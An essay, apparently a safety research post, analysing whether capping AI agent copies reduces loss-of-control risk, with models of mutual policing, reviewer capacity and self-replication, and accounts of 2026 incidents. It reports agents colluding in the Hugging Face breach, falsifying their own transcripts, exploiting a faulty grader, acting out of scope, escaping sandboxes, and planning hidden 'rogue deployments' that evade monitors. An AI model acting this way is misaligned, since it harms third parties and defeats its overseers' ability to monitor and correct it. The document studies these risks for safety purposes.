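The model has n AIs. Each has a capability, x, drawn independently from the same distribution, and some chance of going out of control. When one does, the others catch it if

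C(capabilities of the others) > capability of the rogue

C is the "capture function", which combines the guards' capabilities into a single number. Suppose there are three AIs with capabilities of 5, 4 and 3, and the strongest goes rogue. If the guards cannot cooperate at all, C is the capability of the best guard, which is 4, so the rogue escapes. Without cooperation, catastrophe happens whenever the most capable AI goes rogue, so adding AIs doesn't help. It does harm if more capable AIs are more likely to go rogue, because the best of 100 AIs will usually be more capable than the best of 10.

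If the guards cooperate perfectly, C is the sum of their capabilities. In this example C is 7, and the guards catch the rogue. With perfect cooperation, the risk shrinks towards zero as n grows, provided that the AIs are reasonably well matched and the chance of an AI going rogue doesn't rise steeply with its capability.

Real cooperation would fall somewhere between these cases, so the model divides the total capability of M cooperating guards by M^c, where c is a "collaboration cost". With c at 0.5, the two guards have an adjusted capability of 7/√2, or about 4.95, and the rogue narrowly escapes. The model then multiplies this adjusted capability by a factor a, which is below 1 if hiding is easier than catching.

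The essay gives each AI an average 5% chance of going bad, spreads c evenly between 0 and 1, and uses a range of values for a with a midpoint of about 0.37. When the AIs have not yet diverged much in capability, the probability of catastrophe with 10 of them is 15% or less, with 95% confidence. With 200, it is 1% or less. But after long improvement has left some AIs far ahead of others, the probability is often above 10% even with 200. The essay therefore recommends redundancy only for the early stages of superhuman AI.

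These results assume that the AIs' capabilities are independent and that rogues don't help each other, both of which the essay lists as open questions. The first assumption is too pessimistic for copies of a single agent, because they run on the same weights and have almost the same capability, so no copy is far ahead of the rest. With c at 0.5 and a at 0.37, any eight guards can catch a lone rogue.

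The trouble is that copies with the same weights may also go bad together, as the shared-fault model allows. Suppose m of the n copies turn at once and pool their strength by the same rule as the guards. The guards then win only if

a × ((n − m)/m)^(1 − c) > 1

With the same values of a and c, the guards lose once about 12% of the copies have gone rogue. The outcome depends only on the share of rogues, so going from 100 copies to 10,000 doesn't change it if that share stays the same.

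In the Hugging Face attack, the share was far above 12%. Wijk and colleagues counted 533 agents active on the board during the attack, and over 90% quickly joined it. In their recorded reasoning, the agents acknowledged that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but they tended to help their "peers" anyway. They had ways to restrain each other, such as messages marked "VETO" and "STOP", but used them to keep the joint project running smoothly. The case gives little support to the hope that copies will stop each other without being trained to, though it isn't a fair test of policing, because nobody had asked these agents to guard anything and many had impossible tasks that gave them a common reason to cheat.

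AIs of a different design might be more reliable guards than copies of the same agent. *Don't put all your eggs in one basket*, a 2018 LessWrong post, considers releasing several AI designs that watch one another, and points out that only a majority of them would need to be honest. It also warns that a rogue AI with a modest lead might outwit the others or hide from them, and that beyond some point an AI might improve itself faster than the others could notice. If the plan does work, it is a reason to add monitors built on other models rather than more copies of the agent they monitor.

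### A fixed number of reviewers

People can also monitor the copies, but the number of reviewers is limited. Suppose a company employs 30 reviewers who can each read the records of 40 agent sessions a day, or 1,200 in total. Each copy completes four sessions a day. One session in 400 contains something seriously wrong, and a reviewer who reads that session will always recognise the problem.

| Copies | Sessions a day | Share reviewed | Bad sessions | Caught | Missed |
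|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 400 | 100% | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 4,000 | 30% | 10 | 3 | 7 |
| 10,000 | 40,000 | 3% | 100 | 3 | 97 |
| 100,000 | 400,000 | 0.3% | 1,000 | 3 | 997 |

The reviewers find three bad sessions a day whether there are 1,000 copies or 100,000. If the fault is common, they will discover it just as quickly with more copies and can then stop them all. But in the larger fleet they are less likely to catch a particular bad session before it does damage. Plans shared between copies are even harder to spot, because the evidence may be split between sessions. With 10,000 copies, the chance that reviewers read both halves of a two-session plan is about 0.09%.

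Agent use inside AI companies is also growing far faster than the companies can hire. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* (2026) reports that spending on coding agents by OpenAI's researchers was recently doubling about every month. If sessions grew at that pace, a staff of fixed size that reviewed 30% of them would be reviewing less than 1% five months later.

The Hugging Face investigation shows what reviewing a large group of agents involves. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI with more than a thousand transcripts and a board of over 70,000 messages and files. The board alone held roughly 4,000 items per investigator per day. Ajeya Cotra, one of the three, writes in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026) that they discovered only on the second-to-last day that agents had tried to manipulate their own transcripts. About 7% of the transcripts contained false entries, where an agent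 appeared to run one command but ran another.

AI monitors can read the records and can multiply along with the agents, but they may share the agents' faults. A commenter on the LessWrong version of the investigation complained that the investigators had to analyse the transcripts with the same model that some of the misbehaving agents ran on, and that this would fail badly if the models really were conspiring. People also have to investigate the monitor's alarms. Anthropic's monitor blocked about 21,000 decisions in a month, or 700 a day, which 30 reviewers could just about handle. Ten times as many agents would produce 7,000 a day.

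Matt Chessen of the research organisation RAND tells CBS News, in *What is an "AI swarm"*, that swarms can already do more than people can supervise. If supervision is the main constraint, limiting the number of copies per reviewer makes more sense than limiting the total. A company that wanted to run more copies could then hire more reviewers, or show that its monitors let each reviewer safely oversee more copies.

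### Copies outside the operator's control

A copy limit applies to whoever controls the hardware. If an agent gets its weights onto other machines, the number of copies depends on how much hardware it can obtain.

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, described an early version of this threat in 2023 and returned to it in 2024 as "rogue replication". *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) quotes the 2023 definition, which covers agents that can acquire resources, create copies of themselves and adapt to new challenges. METR's framework did not require an agent to steal its own weights, but the 2025 paper's harder test required the agent to transfer its full weights to another machine and run there. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) adds the risk that an agent will ignore quotas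 or instructions not to multiply. A copy limit is such a quota, so it has to be enforced by something the agent cannot override.

Air and colleagues found that a successful replica could make further replicas, which means that an escaped population could grow exponentially. If it doubled every week, a rate invented for illustration, one copy would become about 1,000 in ten weeks. Starting with 100 escaped copies instead of one would bring the population to any given size less than seven weeks sooner. A limit on the original fleet might therefore give defenders a few extra weeks, which could help if they notice the escape early, but it would not change the final size of the population.

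The final number of copies depends on chips, many of which are outside the companies that build the most capable models. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs within Google and Meta together probably used less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. NVIDIA says that its GB300 system can run 61,400 agents per megawatt, about twice as many as Anthropic reported for its own research. The older H200 would run only 2,600 agents on the same power. Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) notes that these figures exclude power for cooling and networking, so a real site would need more than a megawatt to run that many agents. Someone would also have to pay for the chips and sign the contracts, which is why Karnofsky discusses human allies at length.

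The agents might not have to leave the AI company's machines. Cotra worries about a "rogue deployment", a group of copies that runs there secretly. In her scenario, the group weakens the monitoring and recruits newer models as the company builds them, while the company goes on supplying the chips. In August 2026, she expected agents to be able to set up such a deployment within six months, but not to take over the world in that time. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* suggests agents would want to set one up because their training rewards them for solving problems by whatever means they can find. A limit could still help, but only if inspectors count copies from something the agents can't edit, such as the chips' power draw, rather than from session logs, which the agents might have learned to fake.

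Karnofsky himself doubts that keeping the number small would be safe. If people deliberately ran only a few capable AIs, he argues, there would be unused computing power all over the world, and a single escaped copy could expand into it with little competition. He describes this with a phrase from the researcher Carl Shulman, "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks". But this would require companies to keep building chips they couldn't fully use, and a lasting limit would probably reduce demand for new ones. Running fewer copies also makes an escape less likely. When failures are rare and independent, running 100 copies instead of 10,000 makes a first escape about 100 times less likely, so the spare hardware would have to make each escape about 100 times worse to cancel the benefit.

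## Experiments on more attempts and more agents

The last two sections used invented values for the chance that a copy gets out of control, because nobody has measured it. Researchers have measured how often models do milder things they shouldn't, and how that changes with more attempts. Most of the experiments below run a single model many times. Experiments on groups of agents that can influence each other are closer to the situation a copy limit is meant to prevent, but it is much harder to draw conclusions from them.

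### Forecasting rare failures from a small test

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict the worst behaviour in a large deployment from a much smaller test. A model chooses its words partly at random, so the same query (a single message to the model) might get 999 refusals and then one harmful answer. They call the chance of the harmful answer the query's "elicitation probability". A test that collects one answer per query would probably record a pass here and miss the small risk that the elicitation probability measures.

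If p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities for n different queries, the chance of at least one harmful answer is:

Risk = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

This is the formula for N independent copies, with a separate p for each query. The probabilities vary enormously, and much of the risk often comes from the few worst queries. But a test of 1,000 queries will probably not include the worst query in 100,000.

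The extrapolation rule starts by turning each probability into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises with p. Extreme value theory, the statistics of unusually large values, suggests that the highest scores should follow a straight line:

log(share of queries scoring above ψ) = aψ + b

The researchers fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test and extend the line to rarer queries. They then set the share to 1/n to estimate the score of the worst query in n.

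In practice, each tenfold increase in the number of queries shrinks the exponent of p by the same factor. Suppose the worst query in 100 has a p of 10⁻⁶ and the worst in 1,000 has a p of 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third. If it shrinks by a third with each further tenfold increase, the worst query in 10,000 will have a p of about 0.2%, and the worst in 100,000 about 1.7%.

With these made-up numbers, about 90% of the total risk comes from queries rarer than 1 in 1,000. A test of 1,000 queries would miss most of that risk, and the average p it measured would usually be too low.

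To check the rule, the team had a Claude model write 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They measured how likely four Claude models were to give a particular harmful answer to each query. From tests of 100 to 1,000 queries, they forecast the highest probability they would find among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 queries to forecast the result for 90,000.

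The average error was still 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so some misses must have been very large. The rule underestimated the danger 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. If a safety forecast has to be biased, it is better to overestimate the danger. Forecasts of the chance of at least one harmful answer, based on 1,000 queries, were off by a factor of about 20 on average.

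Another of their experiments is more relevant to loss of control. The team gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet 100,000 different system prompts (standing instructions that tell a model what its job is) and asked it multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and moving its own weights elsewhere. On questions where no prompt in the test had made the model favour the bad option, the new rule's forecast of the highest probability was off by 0.14 on average, compared with 0.18 for the simpler method, so the new rule helped less here. Jones and colleagues also warn that a model's answers to such questions may not match how it behaves in open-ended work.

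The simulated deployments were at most 1,000 times as large as the tests and drew their queries from the same source, so the results don't show how well the rule works when users or agents run into situations unlike those in the test. Each query was also separate from the others, while an agent takes a long series of steps that depend on one another. Estimating p for a copy would require applying the method to whole sessions, which would take far more compute per sample.

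### Cheaper estimates and more attempts

Even for single answers, measuring small probabilities by brute force takes so many samples that Jones and colleagues mostly measured the probability of one fixed sentence. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method that can count any harmful answer with far fewer samples.

They alter a model's internal activity to make an unsafe version that produces harmful answers more often, and sample from that version. They then correct for the change by weighting each answer. If the unsafe version was 1,000 times as likely as the original to write a certain harmful answer, that answer counts as a thousandth of a failure. This technique, called importance sampling, needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than sampling the original model directly. With 500 samples, it could estimate probabilities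 of around 1 in 10,000.

The same team directly tested the effect of more attempts by putting 313 harmful requests to five fairly small models that their developers had trained to refuse. For each request, they collected one answer generated by always choosing the most likely next token, then 10,000 answers generated with the usual randomness.

| Model | Harmful likeliest answer | At least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
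|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% of requests | 99.5% of requests |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The number of attempts matters, more for some models than others. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B look equally safe on a single answer but are ten percentage points apart after 10,000 attempts. A regulator who set limits from a single-answer test would treat them alike. However, a stubborn attacker might repeat the same harmful request 10,000 times, while copies doing ordinary work would mostly get different and more innocent requests.

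Small changes in wording had a surprisingly large effect. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to trick the target. One request to Phi-4 had a probability of about 5 in a trillion as originally worded and 1.5 in 1,000 after rewording. So p depends heavily on the request as well as the agent, and a figure measured on one set of tasks may be badly wrong for another.

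They did manage to use estimates from 30% of the reworded requests to forecast the worst probabilities among the other 70%. This forecast covered only a little over twice as many requests as the estimates came from, so it was much easier than the ones Jones and colleagues attempted. The experiments also covered only single replies from models that do not reason step by step before answering, and used another AI model to judge which answers were harmful.

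Other work tries to reduce the computation these estimates need or to evaluate them better. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sample only from the original model and put more computation into partial answers that seem likely to turn harmful. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) discusses how to compare such methods when underestimates hide real failures and overestimates waste auditors' time.

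### AISI's 122 runs

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests new models for dangerous abilities, and in July 2026 one of its tests of hacking skill went wrong. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs of seven models on two "cyber ranges", simulated networks in which an agent has to find a protected piece of data. AISI wanted to measure the most the agents could do, so it gave them internet access and turned off the filters that normally block hacking requests.

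In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people or organisations outside the test. The worst was an attempt to slip malicious code into a public software project, using invented identities to vouch for it. A human maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

Ten runs out of 122 is 8.2%. If every run had that chance independently of the others, ten more runs would have a 1 − 0.918^10 chance of at least one such incident, or about 57%. For a hundred runs, it would be over 99.9%. The probability argument has lacked a measurement like this, but the results look very different when the runs are split by model.

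Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 out-of-scope actions, across nine runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run, and the five other models took none.

| Model | Runs | Runs with out-of-scope actions | Rate | Projected chance of at least one in ten runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 20.9% | 90% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2.9% | 25% |
| Five others together | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
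| All | 122 | 10 | 8.2% | 57% |

The 57% applies only if someone picks a model at random for each run, in the proportions AISI used, and nobody deploys agents that way. At these rates, about 81 runs of GPT-5.6 Sol would carry the same risk as ten runs of Mythos 5, so a single limit on the number of agents would be far too strict for one model or far too loose for the other.

The separate rates are uncertain too. The five other models had no incidents in 44 runs, but their true rate could still be as high as 6.6% (at 95% confidence), which would mean a 49% chance of at least one incident in ten runs. The gap between the top two models is probably real. If they had the same rate and the runs were independent, there would be a less than 2% chance of GPT-5.6 Sol having at most one of the ten bad runs.

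But the runs were not independent. AISI found that one agent had left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing accounts it had set up. Later agents found and used them. Suppose, for illustration, that five of the nine bad Mythos 5 runs began this way. Then only four in 43 runs went wrong without another agent's influence, and ten isolated runs would have about a 62% chance of an incident, not 90%. This kind of influence does not make a first incident more likely, but it can lead more runs to go wrong afterward. A copy limit would help with that, but so would cleaning up between runs.

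The test conditions also raised the rate. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe that it could solve the challenge only by going outside the permitted scope. AISI doesn't think the mistake fully explains the behaviour, because agents also went out of scope in some runs with correct instructions. AISI cannot say how likely the behaviour is in other settings.

Runs also differ in how much exposure to risk they involve. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, reproduces a timeline from AISI's technical report in which the most serious sequence lasts 34.5 hours. A rate per copy-hour would therefore be more useful than a rate per run for setting a limit on the number of copies.

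None of this was strictly loss of control. The agents already had internet access and did not break out of their sandboxes, and AISI shut down every run within an hour of its first alert. But the behaviour had begun three days earlier, and AISI had no monitor designed to watch the runs live. The 8.2% measures how often agents left the task's scope, so using it as p in the earlier formulas would treat every such lapse as an escape.

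### A hundred agents and a faulty grader

Unlike AISI, whose agents influenced one another by accident, Google DeepMind deliberately put 100 agents together to see how they would collaborate. It published the results on 3 September 2026 as *A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms*. According to the AI research newsletter *Import AI 472* (Clark, 2026), all 100 agents ran on the model Gemini 3.1 Pro. They had to prove 71 mathematical conjectures in a formal language that a computer can check. They could post on a public board, send private messages and read a shared library of accepted proofs. The agents were told not to cheat and that a grader would detect cheating.

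The agents had solved 37 problems honestly after 57 minutes, when one of them found a flaw in the grader that let it redefine the symbols in a conjecture, making the statement trivially true without changing its text. The system automatically added every accepted proof to the library. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* reports that other agents looking there for good techniques found the fake proofs and worked out the trick. Within 27 minutes, the group had "solved" all 34 remaining problems.

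Only 14 agents cheated. Nine ignored the rule from the start, and five cheated after first refusing. Another 24 objected, and 62 never noticed. Those five had seen fake proofs pass without punishment, and one concluded that the warning in its instructions was a bluff. They also had a reason to hurry, because each problem went to whoever submitted a proof first and then disappeared from the pool.

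The objectors audited the library, warned their peers and filed bug reports, and one declared a boycott. They outnumbered the cheats by 24 to 14 but failed to stop them, because they had no way to remove a fake proof or penalise anyone. Their complaints went to a feedback address that nobody was reading. The model of mutual policing in the previous section assumes that guards who are strong enough can catch a rogue, but these guards had no power to act on the evidence they had.

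DeepMind's researchers conclude that developers should give agents communication channels that people can monitor. The Indian Express quotes their argument that agents without legitimate channels will set up hidden ones. Such channels can also help expose cheating, since the objectors discovered it through the same library that spread it. The researchers also want rules for settling disputes and penalties that increase with repeated offences.

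That last point is a weaker argument against isolation than it sounds. An isolated agent could still have found the flaw, but it would have had no library to publish it in. DeepMind didn't run a comparison group without channels, so the experiment can't show which arrangement leads to less cheating. The case for open channels depends on whether agents can be kept isolated in practice. Isolation failed in the Hugging Face attack, and Clark describes another group of agents, apparently OpenAI's, that left 18,000 posts on a German wiki even though they were only supposed to read the web.

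Developers also can't count on agents to object. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) reports tests of seven leading models by researchers at two Californian universities. The results suggest that an agent supervising another may inflate the other agent's performance review if a bad review could get that agent shut down. The DeepMind agents that objected were complaining about rivals taking their problems, which may have made it easier for them to be honest.

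The study also can't show that a larger group is more dangerous, because it used only one group size. The Next Web notes that the behaviour recurred in independent runs, which makes a fluke less likely but doesn't show whether group size mattered. The effect of group size is also hard to estimate from the timing. A hundred agents took 57 minutes to find the flaw, or 95 copy-hours, so perhaps ten agents would have needed nine and a half hours. But the agent that found it did so when it got stuck, after the group had used up many of the easier problems, so the trigger might have been hard problems, whatever the number of agents.

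The agents also had to compete, because there were 100 of them and only 71 problems, and each problem was locked to the first agent that solved it. Ten agents would have had about seven problems each and less reason to copy a cheat. If a smaller group did cheat less, it might be because problems were less scarce. In that case, a developer could get the same benefit by not locking the problems.

An experiment on group size would run groups of, say, 10, 30, 100 and 300 agents several times each, with the same number of problems per agent. It would record how long each group took to find the flaw, what share of the agents then used it and how soon anyone objected. Testing agents one at a time could not replace this experiment. Anderson argues in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that agents that are safe individually are often unsafe as a group.

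### Whether one escaped copy could become many

The weekly doubling in the previous section assumed that an escaped copy can multiply by itself. AISI's *RepliBench*, published in 2025, breaks this ability into four parts: obtaining the model's weights, getting them running on other machines, acquiring money or computing power, and staying active without being shut down. The benchmark has 20 families of tasks covering these parts.

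The best model passed more than half the time in 15 of the 20 families, and in nine of them it did so on the hardest versions. But AISI counted a pass if any of ten attempts succeeded. If each attempt had the same independent chance, a model could pass half the time by succeeding on fewer than 7% of attempts. Allowing ten attempts might be realistic for an agent that can fail without anyone noticing, but it would be much too generous for one whose first failure sets off an alarm.

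The models did best at dealing with companies that rent out computers. They failed completely at a simulated identity check and had trouble setting up copies that would keep running. AISI's *RepliBench* concluded that the models posed no credible threat of self-replication at the time but were improving rapidly. The models tested are now well over a year old, and Air and colleagues reported in 2026 that replicas could make further replicas.

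RepliBench tests the skills needed for self-replication separately, so a model could pass every test and still fail to combine the skills. AISI mainly uses the results as evidence that a model which lacks these skills probably can't replicate itself.

The number of escaped copies depends mainly on how many working successors each one creates, on average, before someone shuts it down. Epidemiologists call the equivalent number for infections R. If R is below 1, every escaped copy's line of successors eventually dies out. If each attempt to create a successor succeeds 7% of the time, a copy would need to make at least 15 attempts to get R above 1.

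Even then, escaped copies can die out early by chance. If R is 1.5 and the number of successors per copy follows a Poisson distribution, a line that starts with one escaped copy dies out about 42% of the time. If ten copies escape together, all ten lines die out only about once in 6,000 cases. A copy limit that kept the number of escapees to one or two could therefore prevent an outbreak that a larger escape would almost certainly start. With an R of 5, though, a line that starts with one copy dies out less than 1% of the time, so the number of escapees hardly matters.

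## Incidents of 2026 and the number of copies involved

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is the clearest real case of many copies acting together against their operators' instructions. OpenAI calls it the first known unauthorised attack by a group of AI agents. In August, Wijk and colleagues published an independent investigation and OpenAI published a technical report, which together give enough detail to ask whether running fewer agents would have prevented the attack. Several other breaches in 2026 seem to have needed only one agent or a few dozen.

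### How the attack grew

OpenAI was using an evaluation called ExploitGym to measure how well two of its models could hack. In each of its 898 tasks, the agent has to break into a piece of software using a particular weakness. OpenAI had turned off some of its usual safeguards to see the models' full ability. From 7 July it launched tens of thousands of agents, some with budgets that let them work for days. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an experimental model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

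Each agent had its own sandbox, but they all fetched software packages from one internal service, where they could see traces of each other's activity. Some agents with impossible tasks searched this service for a way to cheat and found that other agents were running in parallel. On the evening of 8 July, one of them posted a request for help there. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files.

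About ten hours after the first post, another agent with the same task arrived, with far more of its budget left. The founder sent it a file of notes, and the new agent then directed the work of hundreds of agents. While it was active, it handed out about a tenth of all assignments on the board. Most of this work was meant to fool a program that the agents believed would check how they had solved their tasks.

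They turned to Hugging Face hoping it held records that showed how the scoring worked. On 10 July, one agent found working Hugging Face credentials that their owners had left exposed on the internet. Early the next day, it found a way to read files on the company's servers. The share of the board's agents taking part in the attack then rose from about 20% to over 90%, or roughly 700 agents in total.

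Wijk and colleagues had an AI model classify why 100 agents joined during the busiest hour. It labelled 97 as interested in the scorer, 25 as assigned by another agent and 21 as wanting to help their peers. The investigators had no time to check these labels carefully. If the labels are roughly right, most agents joined because they shared a problem, and fewer because another agent told them to.

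The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers and downloaded four private code repositories. In less than 13 hours, they went from having access to a single worker to having administrator-level access in several parts of the company's infrastructure.

The attack had shrunk before anyone stopped it. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents quit at the same moment, for reasons the investigators could not determine. All eleven agents they ranked as the main coordinators were gone by then. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July and disclosed the breach on 16 July. On 19 July, eleven days after the board appeared, OpenAI received the alert that led it to its own agents.

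### What a smaller number might have changed

The first board appeared roughly 19 hours after the evaluation started, about five hours before the main one. If the wait for a first board is inversely proportional to the number of agents, a tenth as many agents would have taken about eight days on average. The chance of any board appearing in a five-day evaluation would have been about 47% with a tenth as many agents and about 6% with a hundredth as many, compared with over 99% for the full number.

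The 47% estimate is based on a single waiting time, so allowing for chance alone, the true figure could be anywhere from 2% to 90%.

Fewer agents would also have had fewer discoveries to pool. Suppose, for illustration, that an attack needs three separate discoveries and each agent has a 1 in 700 chance of making any one of them. If 700 agents share everything they find, the chance that the group gets all three is

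(1 − (1 − 1/700)^700)³ ≈ 25%

If 70 agents pool their discoveries, the chance that they make all three is about 0.09%, nearly 300 times lower than for 700 agents. If 700 agents can't communicate, the chance that any one of them makes all three is about 1 in 490,000. Limiting the number of copies would therefore reduce the risk from a group that pools discoveries much more than the earlier formula for independent failures implies, at least while each discovery is unlikely.

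The real discoveries were less independent than that. One agent found both the credentials and the way to read Hugging Face's files, which would be very unlikely if each find were a 1 in 700 chance. An agent that has made one discovery is probably more likely to make another. Time also matters, since 70 agents running ten times as long might find as much as 700 agents would.

Still, Wijk and colleagues doubt that even a very long-lived agent could have matched some of the group's results, partly because agents risked their own tasks to help the others learn about the scoring. They are less sure how much the collaboration helped the agents overall. Within hours, agents using the board had worked out how to generate the answer to any task. OpenAI wasn't checking how agents got their answers, so the agents could have submitted these for full marks. Instead, they spent days trying to defeat a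 check that didn't exist, and newcomers picked up the mistaken belief from the board. A lone agent might have made the same mistake, but it would not have spread it to a thousand others.

OpenAI could have run far fewer agents and still attempted every task. Even 20,000 agents, the lowest number that fits "tens of thousands", would be about 22 for each of the 898 tasks. The founder and its successor had the same task, so a rule of one agent per task would have prevented that handover. But developers learn from repeating tasks. OpenAI would not know that 198 of the tasks may be impossible if it had not made many attempts and seen every one fail.

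### Causes that would have remained

Agents had started leaving messages before this evaluation. On 12 May, during a training run, an agent that lacked a file left a note on the shared service asking others to upload it. Other agents discovered notes like this the next day, and the notes developed into a message board. OpenAI found and wiped one instance of the service on 6 July after a compromise, and agents built a new board two days later.

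A cap on how many agents run at once would not have prevented these messages, because an agent can read a message after the agent that wrote it has stopped running. In principle, agents that run one after another could pass on everything they learn. On 19 July, agents running on a different experimental model found keys that earlier agents had left in the shared service and used them to regain administrator access. For this kind of collaboration, the relevant number is how many agents have used a service since its operators last cleared it.

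Training had also made the behaviour more likely. OpenAI gives some models an official tool for working with other agents, and believes that using it taught them to collaborate through improvised channels too. Some training runs rewarded them for doing so. During one run that contributed to the experimental model, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed about the same, but more serious kinds, such as sharing data, rose sharply. A limit on copies based on tests early in that run would have been too high for the finished model.

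The impossible tasks probably mattered even more. The 198 tasks that no model had solved made up 22% of the evaluation but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. If 93% of the agents that joined the board were also working on unsolved tasks, removing those tasks would have shrunk the board about as much as cutting the number of agents to a fourteenth.

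OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to join the board the longer they could work on a task. A limit on copy-hours misses this because it counts every hour as equally risky. Suppose instead that an agent's chance of going out of bounds in any hour is proportional to how long it has been running. A ten-hour run is then 100 times as risky as a one-hour run, so 100 agents working for ten hours carry ten times the risk of 1,000 agents working for one hour. A developer that met a copy limit by running fewer agents for longer could therefore increase the risk.

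Heavy agent activity crashed the shared service in early July and set off a security investigation, so OpenAI might have found the earlier compromise later if fewer agents had been running. It still missed how serious the problem was and resumed the evaluation on 7 July. It had also traced a 27 June alert to agents using an improvised message board, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run.

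### OpenAI's plan has no ceiling on agents

OpenAI's action plan covers security, monitoring, alignment and incident response. It includes stricter network isolation, separate layers of defence, and training that discourages cheating and misuse of tools. None of the measures limits how many agents may run in an evaluation or work on one task.

The closest thing to a copy limit was an emergency measure that OpenAI took after the attack. By 23 July, it had shut down all work that used the family of experimental models behind the attack, and two days later it stopped all training and inference for the main model. It also moved the weights to restricted storage and removed the other available copies. In effect, this set a limit of zero running copies for that model and reduced the number of stored sets of weights.

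OpenAI relies on reacting faster to future incidents. An automated monitor reads the agents' reasoning and actions and is meant to notify staff within 30 minutes when it finds something worrying. If staff can't rule out a real problem within another 30 minutes, they are supposed to pause the activity. By the earlier calculation, cutting the response time from eleven days to an hour would prevent as many further failures as cutting the number of agents by a factor of 264.

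OpenAI says that its current monitor would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This is plausible because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. Wijk and colleagues found that agents tried to falsify records of their actions but showed no interest in hiding their reasoning. Agents that hid their reasoning would be much harder to catch.

OpenAI also found in preliminary experiments that the models' tendency to break into infrastructure outside their task fell by a factor of more than 100 when they ran with the system prompt and software it uses for its coding product. When failures are rare and independent, this reduces the risk as much as cutting the number of agents by a factor of 100. But an evaluation meant to reveal a model's full hacking ability may not be able to use all of those safeguards, and this attack and many of the year's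 other breaches began in evaluations.

### Breaches by one agent or a few dozen

A single agent was apparently enough to breach WorkOS, a company that makes software for developers. According to Bot Mutiny's *WorkOS AI Agent Escaped Sandbox, Pulled Customer Data* (2026), a security researcher was testing a hacking agent when it left its sandbox and got into an internal sales tool. The agent first gained access on 25 October and retrieved customer records in bulk on 30 October, when WorkOS noticed an unusual number of queries. This account depends largely on what the researcher told the company.

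The Australian government is investigating a similar case. YAC News' *OpenAI's Agents Went Rogue and Broke Into Government Systems Across Three Continents* (2026) describes one OpenAI agent that read non-public files and wrote files to an internal government server. There is no sign in either case that the agent needed help from other agents. For thefts of this size, the threshold k in the earlier model of joint action is one, so limiting how many agents can communicate would not prevent them. Limiting the total number of runs could still make them rarer.

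The number of agents involved is less clear in some other cases. The Straits Times' *Rogue AI agents broke into Indian firms’ live systems, government says* (2026), a Reuters report, says India's cybersecurity agency announced that models under test had read confidential business records. It adds that Anthropic has disclosed at least four cases of its models hacking external systems in 2026. Three of these, which Anthropic reported in July, were breaches of separate organisations. The article does not give the number of agents or test runs for any of these cases.

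The Indian organisations all learned of the intrusions only because the AI companies told them. Large groups of agents attract more attention. Hugging Face detected its attackers, and Epoch AI caught about 40 agents probing its website on 20 October.

That last case also began with an impossible task. andreyex.ru's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт* (2026), a Russian blog post, describes an experiment by Trajectory Labs, a research company. The company asked agents for the official answers to mathematics problems that did not exist, and repeatedly told them never to give up. The agents searched Epoch AI's site for administrators' passwords and internal records, and some posed as Epoch AI staff. Trajectory Labs says the agents ran on Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch AI could not confirm this.

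Epoch AI set up a test address and a hotline for the agents to see what they would do. In three hours it recorded 487 messages and 36,411 requests, or about five requests a minute from each agent if all 40 were equally active. Running four agents instead of 40 would have cut the traffic, but the probing would probably have happened anyway, because each agent would have had the same hopeless task and order to continue.

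Several breaches also shared a cause outside the AI companies. Centers (2026), in *This team accidentally let AIs loose to attack companies*, reports that some practice networks built by Irregular, a testing firm whose clients include Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, were connected to the real internet. Cross (2026), in *AI Agents Security Breach Hit 10 Orgs in 2026*, counts five cases that those three companies disclosed for July and August. These five may not be independent evidence about the models, because several may stem from the same mistake by Irregular.

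### Could agents start a deployment of their own?

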